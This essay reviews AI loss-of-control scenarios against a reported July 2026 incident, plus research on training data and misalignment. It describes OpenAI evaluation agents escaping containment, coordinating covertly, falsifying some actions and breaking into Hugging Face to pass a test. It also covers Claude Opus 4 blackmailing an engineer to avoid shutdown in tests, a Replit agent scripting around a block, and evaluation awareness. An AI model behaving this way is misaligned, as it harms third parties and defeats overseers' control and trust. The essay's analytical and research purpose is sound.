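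Wijk and colleagues have more detailed evidence on this point because they analysed over a thousand records of the agents' actions and written reasoning. That reasoning may not fully explain an agent's behaviour, and in about 7% of the records the agents had falsified some of their actions. The three investigators, from the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any important removals. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7–13 July. The account of how OpenAI discovered its own role therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

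### What earlier scenarios had anticipated

A fair comparison requires listing what the published scenarios imply about such an incident before it happens, and nobody did this. There are so many scenarios that at least one was bound to match.

The clearest match is in hacking. *AI 2027* predicted that training agents to write code and browse the web would also make them good hackers. When the team graded this prediction in February, they thought it was unclear how well AI could hack without human help, but by the end of July there was much less doubt.

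Scenario writers had also imagined AI systems cooperating without permission, as when Agent-5 makes a deal with China's leading AI in *AI 2027*. Their scenarios mostly involved a few powerful systems with their own plans. The real agents were numerous, started with no contact with one another, and organised themselves within hours. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information that would help the others.

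This surprised Cotra, who had made the 2022 argument about a model that seizes power to control its own rewards. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that she began the investigation expecting to find a few agents that had escaped separately and wanted the answers. She had spent years thinking about how AI might take over, so her surprise is good evidence that people who knew the familiar plots were not prepared for this attack.

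The setting of the July 2026 incident was also unfamiliar. According to Collier, safety researchers in Kokotajlo's 2021 story invent situations in which AI could gain from treachery, and people then argue about the confusing results. In the actual incident, the test itself led to a break-in at another company. RAND's Robot Insurgency could not have prepared players for this, because its script begins after the agents have escaped.

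The OpenAI agents' apparent motive, passing a test, was also more modest than that of Agent-4, which sabotages research to serve its own goals. The model in Cotra's 2022 argument resembles the OpenAI agents more closely because it also tries to get a high score. But that model behaves well for a long time to win people's trust, and Cotra saw little sign that the real agents were trying to deceive people or plan far ahead.

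The human mistakes resemble the safety engineers' checklist more than any of these plots. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Staff traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run that were using a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. They shut it down, made repairs, and resumed the evaluations two days later. The leaders responsible for handling incidents had not understood the message board's significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

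In *AI 2027*, a committee knowingly takes a risk because it fears a Chinese rival. At OpenAI, people saw accurate warnings and let the agents run. This is the first failure listed in the example of the engineer with a stop button. An analyst who asked who had the authority to stop an evaluation, and what would make them use it, might have found this weakness without imagining the attack.

### Finding out who was responsible

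Smith and colleagues concluded from RAND's exercise that governments need to be able to trace such attacks quickly. In July 2026, tracing the real one went as follows:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether the attack affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert leads OpenAI to unexpected behaviour by its own agents, but it sees no connection |
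| 20 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacts the company |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) already attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI system. But according to eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack*, the company did not know which model the attackers had used, or whether it was a commercial service or a model that anyone could download. The company still assumed that there were attackers. By contrast, RAND's players had possible culprits in mind but did not know whether an AI had acted alone.

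Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned what had happened. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen login details and found that Hugging Face had already cancelled some of them because of the attack. The two companies then found other matches in their records.

It took nine days from the first break-in to make the connection, slightly longer than the week that passes between the two turns of RAND's exercise. This supports the players' view that attribution would be slow and would matter. But this case was much easier than theirs, because nobody had died, no government was considering a military response, and the company responsible was willing to talk. A company in a hostile country, or one that feared prosecution, might have kept quiet.

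### Whether this was loss of control

The incident does not meet the international report's 2026 definition of loss of control. The agents operated outside anyone's control for days, and OpenAI's repairs in early July failed to keep them contained. But once OpenAI understood what was happening, it stopped the evaluation, and by 25 July it had halted all use and training of the main model involved. It had to rebuild some of its systems, which is expensive, but probably not "extremely costly" as the term is meant in the definition.

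Under *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix et al., 2025), the incident looks like a deviation, unless the damage turns out to exceed about $1.4 billion. It comes closer to the wording of the European Code of Practice, because nobody could reliably direct the agents for several days. It clearly fits the broader meaning of loss of control that Chin and colleagues propose, because OpenAI tried to keep the agents isolated and failed.

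Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She bases this on how numerous, cooperative, ambitious and deceptive the agents were, though others could reasonably measure the distance differently. At the end of August 2026, she also predicted that within six months the most advanced agents would probably be capable of keeping a hidden operation running inside an AI company. People can score that prediction from March 2027 if they agree beforehand on what counts as capable.

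## How publishing a scenario can change what happens

Publishing a scenario about losing control of AI could make that outcome more likely. People usually ignore this possibility when they score a scenario, as they reasonably would for a weather forecast, which doesn't change the weather. But developers train AI models on text from the internet, which includes these scenarios, so a story might teach models to behave like the AI in it. Officials and executives also read the scenarios, which might encourage a race to build such systems. A story might also contain technical details that help someone cause harm.

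### Hostile AI in the training data

Developers first train a language model to predict text from an enormous collection, a stage called pretraining. In post-training, they teach it to be helpful, refuse harmful requests and solve problems. If most of the AI systems described in the pretraining text deceive their makers, a model that is told it is an AI may behave the same way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. Post-training should correct it, but may fail to do so in situations the training didn't cover.

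Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by training small models that differed only in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The researchers trained one version on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI, including stories about evil machines such as HAL 9000. For the other versions, they added invented articles, research papers and stories in which AI behaved well or badly, which made up about 1% of the text.

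The researchers then gave the models thousands of questions, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer. Another AI model had written the questions from texts about AI safety, including *AI 2027*. In a question based on Agent-4, the model is designing its successor and must decide whether to make it loyal to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to questions that matched the added documents. For the last column, the researchers had post-trained the models and told them they were AI assistants.

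| What the model read about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 41% |
| Ordinary text with most material about AI removed | 31% | 31% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI throughout | 51% | 27% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI only near the end | 67% | 47% |
| Extra text about aligned AI throughout | 9% | 12% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the rise from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that the model had learned to misbehave. The rise also disappeared on questions with no matching documents. The effect was much larger when the researchers added the text near the end of pretraining. Some of it remained after post-training, leaving the model 6 to 10 percentage points worse than the ordinary one, depending on the instructions. Yet the model trained on such text throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues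 suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training.

The fall from 45% to 31% is the closest measure of how existing writing about AI affects a model. But the filter also removed news and research, so nobody can say how much of the fall came from removing frightening fiction. The researchers could afford to train each version only once. The test also had the model choose between two answers, which is much simpler than working alone on a computer for hours.

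OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, found weaker effects in a larger model, similar in size to the company's o4-mini reasoning model. The study used about 340 million tokens of the same documents. It compared three versions of the model, trained on documents about aligned AI, misaligned AI or neither, after further training in mathematics, coding and reasoning. The versions still differed in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but by less. There was no clear difference on average in tests where the model had to carry out tasks, such as coding problems that it could pass only by cheating. On most of the conversational tests, both versions trained on the documents did better than the one that had not been. Training on documents about misalignment may have made the problem more noticeable to the model without making it more inclined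 to misbehave.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, blames fiction for some real misbehaviour. In one of its tests, an AI learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and can blackmail him over an affair. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of trials, while models since Claude Haiku 4.5 never have. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write in the technical account, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, that the model had "most likely" learned how AIs behave from science fiction. When they trained an experimental model on documents about the company's principles for Claude and on stories about admirable AIs, its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, models that started out better aligned remained so through further training.

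This is good evidence that stories can improve a model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that science fiction caused the blackmail, because Anthropic did not remove it from the training data and repeat the test. Training on conversations in which Claude advised people about ethical dilemmas also nearly eliminated misbehaviour in similar tests, without any stories. The researchers attributed much of the misbehaviour to gaps in post-training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat and had not prepared the model to act on its own. As quoted in *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”*, the company more confidently named text portraying AI as evil as the primary cause.

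The type of character may matter too. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes a model trained on 6,000 stories about people, in which helpful characters tended to talk about bees and dismissive ones about crows. The AI assistant picked up more from the characters who resembled it. If this holds for stories about AI, an obvious monster like the Terminator may have less influence than Agent-4, which is a capable and apparently cooperative assistant for much of *AI 2027*.

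### Kokotajlo's raccoons

Daniel Kokotajlo is not very worried about frightening stories in AI training data. In *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*, he compares an AI whose safety depends on not having read such stories to a moon rocket with raccoons in its machinery. He argues that the engineers should remove the raccoons, but the astronauts still shouldn't board, because a company that careless has probably missed other problems.

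He is right about whether anyone should trust such a system. But companies may launch one anyway, and then the effect of stories about hostile AI matters. Suppose a system has a 5% chance of seizing control, and the chance would have been 4.8% if the developer had removed every such story from its training data. Neither version is nearly safe enough to release, but if the company is determined to release one, the 4.8% version is better, and the stories have done some harm. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real difference.

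AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* argues that one scenario adds very little to the text that models read. The extra text in Tice and colleagues' experiment came to about 5.5 billion tokens, and matching it would take about 180,000 copies of a 30,000-token scenario. AI Futures Project also expects post-training to matter more and more. It cites an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone, then wrote a separate script to get around a block. The agent seems to have been trying to finish its task, which post-training rewards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise trying to pass a test.

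Even a small body of text can matter if it describes a particular model. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, during training a Claude 4 model sometimes took on the character of a deceptive AI from Anthropic's earlier research, probably because its training data included the published transcripts. Anthropic needed extra measures to stop this. Scenario writers can avoid part of the problem by inventing names for AIs and companies, as *AI 2027* does with Agent-4 and OpenBrain.

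If stories do influence models, it is also harder to credit writers with foresight. Alexander Turner, a DeepMind researcher quoted by Transformer, notes that much of the misbehaviour found in models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been good, researchers may find only what they look for, or models could have learned the behaviour from the predictions. Turner calls self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical", though he thinks the mechanism is probably real.

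### Encouraging a race

The second worry concerns human readers. *AI 2027* describes a close race in which the leading Chinese company is two months behind OpenBrain. An investor could conclude that the leader will soon be worth a fortune, and an official could conclude that the country has no time for safety rules. If they acted on these conclusions, rivals would hurry too, and the real race would become more like the one in the story.

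Kokotajlo fears that AI companies will put *AI 2027* in their presentations to investors, or cite it when they cut corners on safety, arguing that a less careful competitor might otherwise win. He says this keeps him up at night a bit, though he named no company that had done either.

His first defence is that companies would find another excuse if the scenario didn't exist. This has some support, because American officials were talking about a race before *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. That February, Axios (2025) reported that members of a government commission on China were lobbying lawmakers and officials for a decisive national project on artificial general intelligence. Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race* mentions an order by President Trump to sustain American "global AI dominance" and a speech by Vice President JD Vance, also in February, about keeping American AI the world's gold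 standard. The scenario can't have caused any of these, but it could still have strengthened the idea of a race or brought it to people who hadn't taken it seriously.

The clearest documented case of a senior official reading the scenario is Vice President Vance, who told the columnist Ross Douthat in an interview that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. Some readers took this as proof that the warning had failed, while others were encouraged that a vice president would discuss a pause at all. Vance had been talking about American leadership in AI before the scenario appeared, and Douthat's question mentioned the arms race, so the answer shows little about what the scenario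 changed.

Other uses of *AI 2027* don't settle the matter either. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* called the scenario "a timeline we need to take seriously", the kind of response its writers wanted. Fox Business' *Lawmakers grapple with questions of safety vs speed in AI race* describes a congressional hearing where members of both parties discussed how to balance safety against speed but insisted that the United States had to lead. People with such views could read *AI 2027* and want both better safeguards and a faster American programme.

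Kokotajlo's second defence is that the benefits of warning people far outweigh the risk. He says it would be silly to tell everyone that the bus is heading off a cliff but ask them not to mention it in case the driver accelerates, when the best hope is that the driver hears and brakes. This is a strong argument against secrecy, since the public can't demand safeguards against a danger it has never heard of. The comparison fits governments less well, because at least two are competing and each may think the other will win by slowing down later. Vance's answer suggests that a government in this position needs to know how both sides could stop, as well as that the danger exists. *AI 2040* tries to show how they could, by describing a monitored agreement between the United States and China.

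Researchers could test how the scenario affects readers by randomly assigning policy staff to read the race ending, the slowdown ending, a plain summary of the same risks, or nothing. They could then ask each group how much to spend on speeding up AI and whether to seek an agreement with China. If the race ending increased support for speeding up and the summary did not, Kokotajlo would have reason to change how he presents the warning.

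### Technical detail that helps someone cause harm

A writer who works out how an AI could disable a power grid may produce instructions for doing it. These would help an attacker only if they worked and included something the attacker couldn't easily find elsewhere. Most plots don't meet both conditions. A story in which an AI makes a biological weapon gives a terrorist almost nothing if it doesn't name the organism or the method, and a story that repeats a widely known security flaw adds little.

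A scenario that contains working instructions can do harm even if it is one story among thousands. Many stories about kind machines may outweigh one about a cruel machine in a model's training data, but they don't make the instructions less useful. Post-training can teach a model to refuse to share the instructions, but people can still read them on the original page.

An AI system could also benefit from reading a published scenario. Transformer reports that Claude Sonnet 4 recognised that it was being tested in less than 10% of cases in some evaluations, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it in over 80%. Redwood Research thought this was probably because the newer model had seen such evaluations in training. Tice and colleagues warn that detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning could help the model work out when people are watching. Alek Westover of Redwood argues for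 leaving descriptions of security measures out of training data. A misaligned model would then have to invent its own ways around the measures and would be more likely to make a mistake people could catch.

The detail that critics want from loss-of-control scenarios can also make them risky to publish. An engineer needs to know how a monitor works to judge whether an AI could get past it, but the same information may help an AI do so.

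### What writers can do, and what it costs

Restricting circulation protects against all three effects unless the scenario leaks. Kokotajlo's scenario at OpenAI stayed private, as did the ones he taped to a wall. But the public learns nothing from a private scenario, and outsiders can't find its mistakes. Despite its many reviewers, *AI 2027* drew new objections once it was public. Keeping a whole story private to withhold one dangerous paragraph would sacrifice both public learning and outside criticism.

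A writer can leave out details that would help someone make a biological weapon. Ordinary readers lose very little, because they can follow the committee's vote on Agent-4 in AI 2027 without those details, but critics have to take the missing step on trust. The writer could show the details privately to two or three specialists, who would state publicly whether the step is possible. This works only if readers trust the specialists, and a small group may share the writer's blind spots.

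Omitting detail can also make a misleading story harder to correct. According to Quanta Magazine, Yuval Noah Harari told the story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA on two television programmes and in a newspaper. Amanda Gefter could challenge it because the transcripts of the experiment were public. But publishing transcripts can also be risky, because in the Claude 4 case a model seems to have learned the behaviour recorded in them.

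A writer can add a marker, a unique string of characters, to a scenario so that AI developers can find it and leave it out of their training data, while people can still read all of it. This works only if developers cooperate, and news reports and forum posts that retell the plot won't contain the marker. It also slightly reduces public understanding, since a chatbot that wasn't trained on the scenario may explain it badly unless it can look it up. An AI agent that can look it up can also read any dangerous details in it, so a marker doesn't make it safe to include them.

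Developers can do more than any individual writer. They can filter training data by subject, as Tice and colleagues did, or label stories as examples of good or bad behaviour so that a model learns the difference. Labelling has an advantage, because a model trained without examples of deception may be poorly prepared to reject it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, adding examples of good behaviour worked much better than filtering alone. Many of the examples showed an AI considering a harmful action and deciding against it.

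That result doesn't clearly favour publishing positive branches, in which people keep control, because fiction had mixed results. Tice and colleagues also tried classic stories rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful artificial companion. These did much worse than documents about AI facing the same sorts of dangerous choices as in the test. Anthropic's stories did help, even though many were about ordinary difficult conversations, and its researchers aren't sure why. If a single frightening scenario is too small to affect a model, so is a single hopeful one, and developers who want a million good examples can generate them.

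The better reason to publish a positive branch is that it gives people something to aim for and critics something to test. It could make the public complacent if the writers choose the happy ending first and then remove every obstacle to it. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* did start from a chosen outcome, so readers need to know that and which steps the writers found hardest to believe.
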